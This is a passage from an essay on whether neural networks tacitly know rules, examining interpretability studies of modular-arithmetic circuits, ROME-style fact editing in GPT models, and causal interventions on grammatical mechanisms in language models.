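The Pizza network makes up for its weakness on opposite numbers by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another. It got 32.8 per cent of sums right with only its main circle and 91.4 per cent with three, while the Clock network got every sum right with three. Evans hoped to identify a speaker's theory from the pattern of what she loses, and this works here because, with one circle left, the Pizza network fails on pairs separated by particular distances, whereas the Clock network's accuracy does not depend on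 the distance.

When the researchers varied the strength of attention between these two extremes, the networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and some may have combined the two. Many networks used neither method. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that learned the task, and about a tenth of the networks with two to four layers, met the researchers' test for a circular arrangement. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the researchers left most of these unexplained.

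### Which rule does each network know?

All these networks add correctly, but so would a table with 3,481 entries. To say what each network knows about addition, we have to identify which theory of addition its causal structure mirrors.

At school, we might learn to add the numbers and subtract 59 if the total is 59 or more. The subtraction rule applies to 1,711 of the 3,481 pairs. Neither the Clock nor the Pizza has a step that operates on just those pairs, because going past the top of a circle needs no special treatment. So a network that runs either algorithm does not tacitly know the school rules, even though it conforms to them perfectly. It tacitly knows something closer to the trigonometric rules, and it doesn't need the concept of a cosine to do so.

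Whether the Clock and Pizza networks know the same rule depends on how detailed the theory is. If it specifies only that each number has a position on several circles and that the two numbers' positions together determine the answer, both networks know it. Such a theory is roughly at Peacocke's level 1.5, which concerns the information a system draws on rather than its algorithm. If the theory also specifies that each circle supports every sum equally, it is true only of the Clock network.

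McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, defend the more general description. They compare these networks to an old method that uses remainders. To add 10 and 3 modulo 12, we can work separately with the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4. The sum leaves a remainder of 1 in both cases. Each remainder narrows the possible answers to a small set, and 1 is the only number below 12 in both sets.

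The numbers 59 and 113 are prime, so they cannot be split up in this way. McCracken and colleagues argue that the networks do something similar with approximate sets of numbers that lie close together on a circle. Each circle picks out a set containing the answer, and combining the circles identifies the answer itself. The theory predicts that the number of circles a network needs will grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. Their experiments with Clock and Pizza transformers and ordinary feed-forward networks agreed with this prediction.

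The general and detailed descriptions can both be true of the same network, since the detailed one describes a way of carrying out the general one, so they are not rivals in Quine's sense. The Clock and Pizza descriptions are rivals because they conflict over which causes are involved in computing which sums, and an experimenter can find out which is true of a given network.

A poor choice of description can also hide a rule. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, since 9 and 27 leave remainders of 2 and 6. To multiply 2 by 6, we add the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5 modulo 7. These networks had seemed to use a messier algorithm than networks trained to add, with every frequency involved, because the frequencies used to describe them suit addition but not multiplication.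 When the researchers listed the numbers by exponent, only a few frequencies mattered, as in addition. An experimenter who looked only for the usual frequencies could have concluded that the network had no simple rule.

### Matrices or cards?

Clock and Pizza are different algorithms found in different networks. A harder disagreement arose over another exactly specified task, when two groups trained networks in the same way but described what they found differently.

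The network is given two shuffles of five cards and has to find the single shuffle that has the same effect as the first followed by the second. There are 120 possible shuffles. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine in this way a group.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argue that the network represents each shuffle by a matrix, a square table of numbers. Multiplying the matrices for two shuffles gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. The researchers recovered the 4 × 4 matrix for the combined shuffle almost exactly from the hidden units. Removing the matrix component raised the error from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Their proposal also covers the Clock algorithm, since a matrix can represent a rotation by an angle.

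Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up and found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, apart from one trivial case. They think most of its units track where cards go. One unit might check whether the two shuffles together move the card in place 5 to place 1. The first shuffle moves that card to some place, and the second moves a card from some place to place 1. If the two places are the same, the card ends up in place 1.

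The unit makes this comparison by adding two numbers that cancel when the places match. Suppose the five places have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and the value for the first shuffle enters with its sign reversed. If the first shuffle moves the card to place 2 and the second takes a card from place 2, the total is −2 + 2 = 0. If the second takes a card from place 1 instead, the total is −2 + 4 = 2, and the unit signals that the card has not arrived. But some mismatches give a negative total, which the unit replaces with zero, so a second unit with the signs reversed is needed to detect them.

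This account predicts, surprisingly, that the network should improve if each unit kept the size of a negative total instead of replacing it with zero, because one unit could then do the work of both. When Stander and colleagues made this change in 128 trained networks, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent and the error fell. They argue that the matrix account does not predict this result, and that most of the evidence for matrices also fits their own account.

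Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that both groups of researchers had described real features of the same units. In the main example, the matrices act on five evenly spaced points in a four-dimensional space, and each point can be thought of as one of the five places. Multiplying a point by the matrix for a shuffle gives the point for the place where that shuffle sends the card. A researcher can therefore find matrices by looking at the numbers, or find cards moving between places by looking at which shuffles produce the same response.

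To test the combined account, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. An explanation that leaves out something important will usually make the guarantee too weak to be useful. The program guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. It guaranteed nothing for about half. A similar program based on the card account alone guaranteed nothing for any of them, although the researchers say this could be partly because of how they wrote the program.

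They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the card account could not fit, and the results went in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the account, but passing them did little to confirm it.

The dispute is only partly settled. In the networks that Wu and colleagues understand, the causal structure seems closer to the card account. A complete circuit of the kind they describe needs at least 25 units, one for each pairing of two points, and an experimenter could disable one of these checks without disabling the others. A single rule for multiplying whole matrices has no such parts. On the mirror constraint, this favours a theory with a separate rule for each check, even though the matrices also describe the units correctly. For about half of the networks, nobody yet knows which theory the causes mirror, although the task is fully specified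 and the network has only one hidden layer.

### The same picture from different causes

These arithmetic networks are fairly orderly inside, at least where researchers have understood them. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) suspect that conventional training usually produces less orderly networks, with what they call fractured entangled representations. A representation is fractured if the network splits up, and so partly duplicates, what should be a single piece of information. It is entangled if behaviours that should be independent affect each other.

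Two networks can draw the same image even though changing single weights alters it in orderly ways in one network and haphazardly in the other. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) treats such cases as pairs of representations that we can't distinguish by observation alone but can distinguish by intervening.

The pair resembles Syst and List up to a point, since the outputs match, the causes differ, and a small internal change reveals the difference. If the picture is a face, changing a single weight in one network might widen both eyes, just as a single change in Syst alters all 25 strings that begin with b, while a fractured network might need a separate change for each eye.

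The comparison with List fails if the network is entangled. Editing one of List's entries changes nothing else, but editing an entangled network to change one eye might also bend the mouth. Such a network has low coverage because its information is fractured and low selectivity because it is entangled, so it is more like the overlapping network from the discussion of edits.

A picture also lacks the exact rules that made the arithmetic tasks useful, so someone who calls a change to a face orderly is relying on her own idea of the parts of a face. A network could divide the picture systematically in a way that no viewer would recognise, just as the multiplication networks seemed disorderly until someone found the right way to list the numbers. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to state beforehand which parts of the image should change together and score every edit to a single weight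 against that prediction.

The addition networks show that conventional training does not always lead to disorder. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied developed separate groups of units for its five circles, and weight decay helped remove the memorised answers. The hypothesis concerns a tendency, so these networks do not refute it. Modular addition is also so regular that an orderly solution needs smaller weights than a disorderly one, and the same may not be true of drawing a face.

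## Stored facts in language models and the weakened criterion

The networks in the previous section learned rules that someone could write out in full. A language model learns from ordinary text, and nobody has a list of the rules it might have picked up. Budding therefore looks at facts, such as the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. She argues that language models can know facts tacitly in Davies's sense, although Davies denied that distributed networks could. She also argues that experiments on early language models suggest some of them do.

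### Budding's three conditions

Budding takes three conditions from Davies and illustrates them with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

His first requirement, semantic description, is that the inputs and outputs represent something. Budding thinks a language model meets it because words refer to things by convention. This makes the requirement easy to meet, since the convention belongs to the people who read the words and the network need not play any part in it.

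Causal systematicity is the main condition. In her example, one process should produce all the answers about the Eiffel Tower, and another should produce all the answers about the Brandenburg Gate.

The third condition is syntactic structure, which requires inputs about the Eiffel Tower to share a property that triggers the right process. Budding thinks this is too strict for language models. Instead of an identical shared property, she requires only that the model place inputs with similar meanings close together in a vector space. She attributes this to the embedding layer, the first step in a language model, which gives similar vectors to words with similar meanings.

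She calls the new condition functionally equivalent to the old one because nearness lets the model detect that two inputs have similar meanings and makes the model likelier to process them similarly. She admits that it is hard to confirm that the pathways are identical, and relies on indirect evidence from experiments that edit facts.

### Does nearness ensure a shared mechanism?

The two networks for 125 strings show that it does not. "Bam" and "dam" differ in two letter units, so the distance between them is √2, or about 1.4. "Bam" and "ben" differ in four, so the distance is 2. The rule for b covers "ben" but not "dam", even though "dam" is nearer to "bam".

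A better choice of vectors could fix that, but the distances between inputs would still not distinguish a network that has the rule from one that doesn't. The rule network and the list network have the same letter units, so the distances between their inputs are exactly the same. A network is likely to treat nearby inputs alike, because small differences in its input usually make small differences to its output, but 25 similar mechanisms would also treat 25 similar inputs alike.

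Davies required the shared property to determine what the input causes, and nearness alone doesn't determine that. We could repair Budding's condition by requiring one mechanism to respond to every input in a certain region of the space and to none outside it. But lying in that region would then be a shared syntactic property in Fodor's sense, so the repaired condition would be the same as Davies's original one. Budding may be right that language models can meet the requirement, but if they do, it doesn't need to be weakened.

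The embedding layer is also the wrong place to look for a shared mechanism. Most of Budding's evidence comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. In the models they describe, a token's first vector depends only on the token and its position. At a given position, the word "coffee" starts with the same vector whether the text describes coffee in a cup or in a can, and context affects it only in later layers. For the same reason, the embedding layer cannot give two whole sentences about the Eiffel Tower a common representation. Any shared processing of the two sentences must happen in later layers, and only an experiment there can show whether a single mechanism handles both.

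### Tracing a fact

Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", a GPT model predicts "Seattle". To find out which internal states matter for this, Meng and colleagues used a form of activation patching that they call causal tracing. After a normal run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely. She then runs the model once more with the noise, but restores one state from the normal run. The effect of that state is

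indirect effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one state restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

In tests on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring the contributions of the feed-forward parts recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring those of attention recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers retrieve stored information about a subject at the end of its name, and that attention in later layers then copies this information to the end of the sentence.

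### Rewriting it

To test this account, they rewrote facts in a single layer with a method called ROME (rank-one model editing). ROME treats W, the second set of weights in a feed-forward part, as a memory. The activations of the middle units form a key, k, and the output Wk is the value stored under that key.

Suppose we want the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. ROME first finds the key k* for the subject by averaging the activations at the end of its name over 50 random pieces of preceding text. It then searches for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" without much changing how it would continue "Space Needle is a". Finally, it changes the weights so that the key produces the new value:

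W_new = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

C is a matrix, estimated from Wikipedia text, that describes how keys usually vary. It follows from the formula that any other key k receives a share of the same change, equal to

k*ᵀC⁻¹k / k*ᵀC⁻¹k*

If we leave out C for simplicity and k* is (1, 0), then the key (0.8, 0.6) gets 80 per cent of the change and the key (0, 1) gets none. So an edit spreads to neighbouring keys, more strongly the closer they are to k*, whether or not they have anything to do with the edited fact. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposes that correlations between internal vectors are the main source of the unwanted side effects of editing.

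Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements from CounterFact, a collection they made. For each edit, they tested the model on paraphrases of the edited statement and on neighbours, which are other subjects with the same original answer. For example, if an edit makes the model place Paris outside France, the model should still place Marseille in France. The table also shows results for fine-tuning, which here means training one layer further on the new statement.

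| Model | Paraphrases where the new answer is more probable | Neighbours where the original answer is more probable |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.1% | 78.9% |

These scores are looser versions of coverage and selectivity, because they only compare the probabilities of two answers and don't require the model to give the predicted one. In one example, the researchers edited the model to change the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The model then described him as the inventor of the first vaccine, and placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

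Budding thinks this is largely the pattern we should expect if the edited part is a causal common factor. She is cautious because neither score is perfect, which could mean that some edits missed the common factor or that the factors for different facts overlap. But the neighbour scores were already well below 100 per cent before editing, and ROME lowered them by only 2.7 points in GPT-2 XL and 4.1 in GPT-J.

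Overlap may matter more when edits accumulate. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, reports that after 25 successive ROME edits, GPT-2 XL retained none of the edits, and its answers about other facts had changed too. MEMIT, a related method that spreads each change over several layers, did not cause this failure in the same test on GPT-J.

The high paraphrase scores are also less surprising than they look, because the paraphrases keep the subject's name and change the words around it. A GPT model reads from left to right, so the words after "Space Needle" cannot affect the key at the end of the name. ROME accounts for the words before the name by averaging the key over different preceding texts. Every paraphrase therefore produces almost the same key at the point of the edit. The scores do show that later layers can use the new value however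 the sentence expresses the relation.

### Editing works where the fact was not

Meng and colleagues found that, on average, edits worked best in the middle layers, where tracing effects were also largest. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether editing success also tracked tracing effects for individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J had learned and edited each one in several layers. If an edit works by replacing the stored fact, it should work better in a layer where tracing finds that fact.

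The tracing effect was a poor predictor of whether an edit succeeded. In layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. ROME's average success score was 99 per cent in layer 6 and above 96 per cent in every other layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and two other tasks, using several editing methods, and tracing never explained more than another 3.2 per cent of the variation.

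They suggest that information builds up over many layers, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. They conclude that tracing and editing are ways of answering different questions, and that a successful edit may not add evidence about where the model stored the fact.

Budding discusses this result and accepts that tracing may miss the common factor, or find only part of one that extends over several layers. But the result raises a more serious problem for her argument. Suppose a model had 20 separate entries for 20 ways of asking where the Eiffel Tower is. A strong new value, inserted at the end of the name, might outweigh all 20. The edit would then generalise perfectly, although the original model had no common factor for the fact. The edited model would have one, but only because the experimenter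 had inserted it.

Singh's own editing method is an extreme case because it doesn't change the model at all. It keeps the new facts in a table outside the model, and when a question matches an entry, it raises the score of the stored answer at the last step. On CounterFact, Singh reports an overall score of 0.893 for this method, against 0.797 for ROME. This is one independent researcher's result, and other methods beat his in some tests, but a literal list can evidently do well on the kind of test Budding relies on.

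To show that the original model had a common factor, an experimenter would have to trace the same fact through many wordings, remove the state they share, and check that the model then fails on all of them. The experimenter would also have to repeat the test in newer models. Budding notes that her evidence comes from an early model, and thinks it reasonable to assume that later ones also have tacit knowledge because they perform better. But better performance shows only that a model conforms more closely to the rules, which could also result from a longer list.

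### Is a fact a rule?

If such an experiment showed that one state was responsible for every answer about where the Eiffel Tower is, the model would be causally systematic relative to the pattern formed by those questions. Budding uses "semantic rules" broadly enough to include representations of single facts, so she would count this as tacit knowledge of a rule.

However, Ben has the same kind of structure. He can recognise "bat" in capitals, in italics and in various people's handwriting, and a single memorised entry may serve all of them. That entry would be one cause with many effects, but Ben still doesn't have the rule for b. The traveller with the phrase book might likewise understand "Fa" in any accent, but one state per sentence is still a listiform theory. So a common factor for the Eiffel Tower's location would rule out a separate entry for each wording, but not a separate entry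 for each fact.

The editing scores can't rule out one entry per fact either. They measure whether an edit changes the model's answers to paraphrases and leaves its answers about neighbouring facts the same, and a model with one entry per fact would do both. Meng and colleagues also found that the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. A model with a single state for the link between the two, and a general way of reading it in either direction, would need only one edit.

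Two kinds of further structure would satisfy the mirror constraint for something more general than a fact.

A model might represent a fact's subject and relation separately. Suppose it has stored the city, designer and opening year of 1,000 landmarks, or 3,000 facts in all. No rule can derive the Eiffel Tower's city from its name, so the model has to store each fact somewhere. But it could still retrieve them by a general method, with one state for each landmark and one mechanism for each relation. The "city" mechanism would then pick out the city from any of the 1,000 landmark states. If that mechanism failed, the model would lose all 1,000 cities and keep the other 2,000 facts, whereas a model with 3,000 separate entries could lose one city at a time.

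Meng and colleagues' account roughly fits this pattern, since the middle layers recall properties of the subject and later layers pass them on. But each of their edits changes one fact about one subject, so they don't test whether one mechanism handles a given relation for every subject. *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) traces the words for the relation instead of the subject and applies the same kind of edit there. Such an edit would be evidence of a general mechanism if, for example, it made the model name the designer of every landmark when asked which city the landmark is in.

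The other is a rule that derives one fact from others. If a landmark is in a city and the city is in a country, then the landmark is in that country. Suppose the 1,000 landmarks are in 50 cities, and 40 of them are in Paris. A model without the rule needs 2,050 entries: 1,000 for the landmarks' cities, 50 for the cities' countries and 1,000 for the landmarks' countries. A model with the rule needs only the first 1,050 entries and the rule. In that model, the entry for Paris's country helps to produce the answers for 40 landmarks, and the rule helps to produce all 1,000. If we changed that entry from France to Italy in both models, the first would still place the 40 landmarks in France, but the second would place them in Italy.

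### Do edits carry over to implied facts?

Budding proposes this test in *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?*, a Cursor interview about her doctoral thesis. She would edit a model to place Paris in Italy, then ask it about the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower. She says that a model that applied the change consistently might have some form of knowledge, though she regards tacit knowledge as a limited form. This test is harder than paraphrase, and the results so far are much worse.

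The thesis, *What do language models know when they know language?* (2025), goes further than the article in specifying how to intervene. It draws criteria from James Woodward's theory of causal explanation, on which a cause is something we could intervene on to change its effect. Budding applies these criteria to two existing methods and finds preliminary evidence that at least one identifies tacit knowledge. No one seems to have published a reply to her argument yet, although *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) cites the article.

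In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) built RippleEdits, a set of 5,000 edits, to test whether changing a fact in a model also changes the facts it implies. For example, an edit that places Rome in France should also place the Colosseum there. The three editing methods they tried on five models usually changed the fact itself but often failed to change what followed from it, though larger models did better.

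In one of their examples, an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then give the same answer about "Prince Roger Nelson" and say that Nicholas is a sibling of Prince. It should also give the profession of Prince's sibling and name the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who was Prince. *SUIT* (2025), which introduces an editing method of that name, reports scores on each kind of question for 100 edits about well-known subjects. AlphaEdit, the third method in the table, is designed to restrict its changes to directions that don't affect other stored facts.

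| Question after the edit | AlphaEdit | SUIT | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same fact, with another name for the subject | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.131 |
| A fact that follows logically, such as the reverse of "sibling" | 0.210 | 0.257 | 0.188 |
| A further fact about the new answer, such as the sibling's profession | 0.482 | 0.497 | 0.256 |
| The edited fact, reached through another fact, such as who founded a company | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

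For AlphaEdit and SUIT, this is close to what we would expect from a list of facts. The new entry works under another name, but the model never uses it to answer a question that refers to Prince only indirectly. Still, the zeros don't show that the model had no general way to combine facts. These methods, like ROME, store the new value under a key that the name produces. The question about Paisley Park Records doesn't contain Prince's name, so the model may identify Prince partway through its calculation without producing that key. The model might also have failed such questions before the edit.

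Singh includes the missing comparison with unedited models, in a matched test of 100 edits that combines the different kinds of question into one score. GPT-J scored 0.074 without an edit and 0.131 after ROME. Qwen2.5-7B, a newer model, scored 0.152 without an edit and 0.145 after ROME, so the edit did not help. Leaving the weights alone and putting the new fact in the prompt gave the best results, 0.396 for GPT-J and 0.438 for Qwen2.5-7B. Cohen and colleagues had also found that this method did best.

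So the same models can draw at least some of the consequences when they read the new fact in a prompt, but not when an experimenter inserts it into their weights. The poor results of editing are weak evidence that a model lacks general rules for combining facts, since those rules may not apply to a fact inserted this way. The better results with prompts are not strong evidence that it has such rules for its stored facts, because it might combine sentences in a prompt differently from how it answers from memory.

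More recent work has not settled the question. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. It compares their scores on the logical consequences of edited facts before and after an improvement to the editing method. The scores stayed at 0.33 for one model and 0.50 for the other, but only nine edited facts were available for the first model and eight for the second.

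*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) instead edits the linked facts together. On 200 questions that require two to four steps, its method's average score was 9.4 per cent higher, in relative terms, than the best rival's. The method is useful for correcting a model, but it resembles the search-and-replace procedure that changed a whole row of the phrase-book speaker's memory. When an experimenter changes the linked facts herself, a correct answer can't show that the model would have derived one fact from another.

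A better test of the rule from city to country would replace states inside the model. An experimenter could ask which country the Eiffel Tower is in, find the state that stands for Paris, and replace it with the state for Rome from a question about the Colosseum. If the answer changed to Italy, and the same swap worked for the other 39 landmarks in Paris, the model would be deriving the country from the city. It might still use a separate mechanism for each of the 50 cities, just as Evans's speaker might combine names and predicates with ten states or with one. To check, the experimenter would have to disable the mechanism that combines the facts for Paris and see whether the model could still name the countries of landmarks in the other 49 cities.

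## Rules of grammar and arithmetic in language models

A language model has to store facts such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, but it can't store every English sentence or every sum, so it must have something more general for those. This may differ from the rule in a grammar book or an arithmetic lesson. For example, the model might have separate mechanisms for questions and relative clauses, where a linguist has one rule for both.

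### One mechanism for seven constructions?

In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the object of "liked", although an object normally comes after the verb. Linguists call "who" a filler and the empty place after "liked" a gap. Many theories of grammar hold that fillers and gaps work in the same way across very different constructions. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tests whether language models process seven of these constructions in the same way. It also counts the constructions in 16,622 English sentences from the web.

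| Construction | Example | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question with "know" | I know who the man liked. | 308, including "wonder" |
| Embedded question with "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked. | (counted above) |
| Direct question | Who did the man like? | 82 |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked was late. | 504 |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked. | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked was the boy. | 6 |
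| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked. | 6 |

They paired each sentence with one that has no filler. "I know who the man liked" can end there, but "I know that the man liked" needs an object such as "him". In three Pythia models, an open family with 1.4 to 6.9 billion weights in these tests, they used distributed alignment search to learn a single direction in the model's internal state. Copying the value along that direction from the "who" sentence into the "that" sentence should make the model expect a full stop. They then tried directions learned from six constructions on the seventh, and measured the effect by

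score = log(odds after the swap) − log(odds before the swap)

The odds are the probability of the continuation that suits the source sentence divided by the probability of the one that suits the base. A score of 0 means the swap did not change the odds, and a score of 9 means it multiplied them by about 8,000.

In the smallest model, the average score at the verb was about 9. Scores differed by only about 0.5 between directions trained on the construction being tested and directions that were not, and this difference was not statistically reliable. The directions had much less effect on two control tasks, verb agreement ("The boy that the man liked is") and a task with the same choice of next word but no filler. This is good evidence that the constructions share a variable, something like "an object is still missing".

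Constructions can share a variable without sharing a rule, because one mechanism might set the variable when the model reads "who" and another when it reads "it was the boy that". The direction would still transfer. Kumon and Yanaka (2026) raise this objection in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* and look for the mechanisms themselves. They patched the output of one attention head at a time in Pythia 1B and found that the same three heads stood out across the filler-gap constructions. These heads carry information from the filler to the verb. Larger Pythia models and two of Google's Gemma 3 models, the bigger with 12 billion weights, also had a shared mechanism.

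To test whether the three heads mattered more widely, they multiplied the heads' activations by factors from 0.8 to 1.5 and tested the model on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. As the factor increased, accuracy rose or held steady on nearly all the filler-gap tests, which included kinds of gap they had not used to find the heads, such as missing subjects. This is evidence of broad coverage, in the sense used earlier for edits.

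Selectivity was poor, because the stronger heads also noticeably improved several other areas of grammar, including the use of "themselves", of "any" and "ever", and of nested clauses. They improved subject-verb agreement too, but only when other words separated the subject from the verb, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads may help with sentence structure more generally. On the strict criterion, these heads do not give the model a rule for fillers and gaps alone. They fit better with a theory with one rule for connecting separated parts of a sentence and further rules about what to connect.

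The same method can also show that a model relies on largely different parts for a group of constructions. "Any" and "ever" are acceptable in "No student liked any" and in conditionals, questions and several other settings, but not in "The student liked any". Some linguists have proposed a single condition for all of these settings, based on which inferences a sentence allows. For example, "No student ate fruit" implies that no student ate apples, whereas "The student ate fruit" does not. In Pythia 1B, the important attention heads and feed-forward parts varied from one setting to another, so the causes of the model's behavior do not mirror a theory with that single condition.

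### Grammar, frequency and likeness

Transfer was stronger between some pairs of the seven constructions than others, though it should have been equal if the model had exactly the linguist's rule. The largest difference at the verb came from animacy, which is not part of that rule. The average score was about 11 when the training and test sentences were both about people ("who the man liked") or both about things ("what the man built"), and about 7 when they differed. Part of this gap may come from the next word, since the alternative to a full stop was usually "him" in sentences about people and "it" in sentences about things.

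Boguraev and colleagues also compared the constructions on four features, including whether the filler is a question word or a whole phrase and whether the clause sits under a verb or a noun. Directions transferred better between constructions that matched on these features, though not every feature mattered at every position in the sentence.

Boguraev and colleagues also expected mechanisms to transfer from common constructions to rare ones. Transfer did tend to be greater to rare constructions and, weakly, from common ones. But there was little transfer from relative clauses, the most common construction, or to topicalization, one of the two rarest. The researchers attribute both exceptions to how much these two constructions differ from the others. This is plausible, but with only seven constructions and four features, an explanation of this kind is easy to find.

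Results from a smaller model contradict the frequency account more directly. In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) studied a model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child has heard by age 12. They expected directions to transfer from common questions to rare topicalization and found the opposite.

| Direction learned from | Score on questions | Score on topicalization |
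|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10.56 | 6.21 |
| Topicalization | 7.82 | 9.79 |

The direction from topicalization kept 80 per cent of its effect when moved to questions, while the direction from questions kept 59 per cent. The gap closed with further training. Frequency may affect when a model learns a mechanism more than which mechanism it learns. Kumon and Yanaka followed Pythia 1B through its 143,000 training steps and found that embedded questions had nearly reached their final scores by step 4,000. Pseudo-clefts had still not reached theirs at step 10,000, but they eventually converged on the same mechanism.

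The transfer scores may also overstate how general the variable is. Kumon and Yanaka trained directions by the same method, but the directions failed to generalise to sentences with entirely new vocabulary and a new template. Patching whole components gave consistent results on the original and new sentences. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses a further safeguard, keeping the sentences but replacing the target words with arbitrary ones. If a direction trained on arbitrary targets transferred just as well, the transfer would not be evidence about grammar.

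Linguists' grouping of constructions predicts which ones share a mechanism, and the similarity between constructions predicts how much they share. Boguraev and colleagues ask how causally systematic a syntactic behaviour has to be to count as rule-like, and point out that the relevant categories may be just as fuzzy in people as in language models.

The rule for gaps in phrases joined by "and" is fuzzy. "I know what she looked down and saw" is fine, but "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong. A traditional rule forbids a gap in only one of the two joined phrases, which would exclude both sentences. People's judgments of such sentences vary by degrees. *Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) reports that the judgments of 25 language models correlated with people's at between 0.54 and 0.80.

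Researchers learned a direction from ordinary embedded questions in three small models and applied it to 33 types of sentence with "and". The direction had more effect in sentences where the model more strongly predicted a gap. The models seem to use their ordinary filler-gap mechanism in these sentences, while something else blocks it to a degree that depends on the words. This matches the structure of a theory with a general rule and a graded condition on it, rather than any theory that bans these gaps outright.

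### Agreement

An English verb agrees in number with its subject, even if another noun is closer, as in "the men in the park are". At least two theories of this rule give the same result for every sentence. In one, a singular subject gets a mark that calls for a singular verb, and a plural subject gets a different mark that calls for a plural verb. In the other, only plural subjects get a mark, and the verb is singular whenever the mark is missing.

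An intervention can decide between these theories where behaviour can't. On the second theory, singular is the default, so removing the plural mark from "men" should produce "is". On the first, it should leave the verb with no number. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, tried such an intervention on Pythia-70M, using sparse autoencoders to find the components that represent number. Removing the plural components from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject made it produce plural verbs. The corresponding singular components were less effective. Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b gave similar results.

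This favours the theory with one mark, though "less effective" does not mean "ineffective", and the models may use a little of both. Choosing between the two theories is a small, clear example of the question Quine thought made no sense. Solinsky and Pakhomov also found plural components on nouns that they could alter without affecting the verb. An experimenter who only read the model's activations would have counted these components as part of the rule.

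Researchers have traced a chain of variables in a language model, from "plural noun" to "plural main subject" to "generate a plural verb". The last variable comes closest to a rule because it promotes "are", "do" and "have" alike. To show that it is a causal common factor for all plural verbs, an experimenter would have to disable it and check that the model fails on all of them together.

*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) searches larger models, up to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion weights, for a single axis along which reversing the model's state switches the verb between singular and plural. When the model writes freely, the method applies this reversal only where "is", "are", "was" or "were" is already a likely next word. That restriction is sensible for steering a model, but it means the method doesn't test how selective the reversal is.

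Verb agreement may share a mechanism with other kinds of agreement, as in "these books" or "the women saw themselves". Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, compared 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. For each phenomenon, they picked out the 1 per cent of units that responded most differently to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. On average, different kinds of agreement shared 15 to 23 per cent of these units, while agreement and other phenomena shared 6 to 8 per cent.

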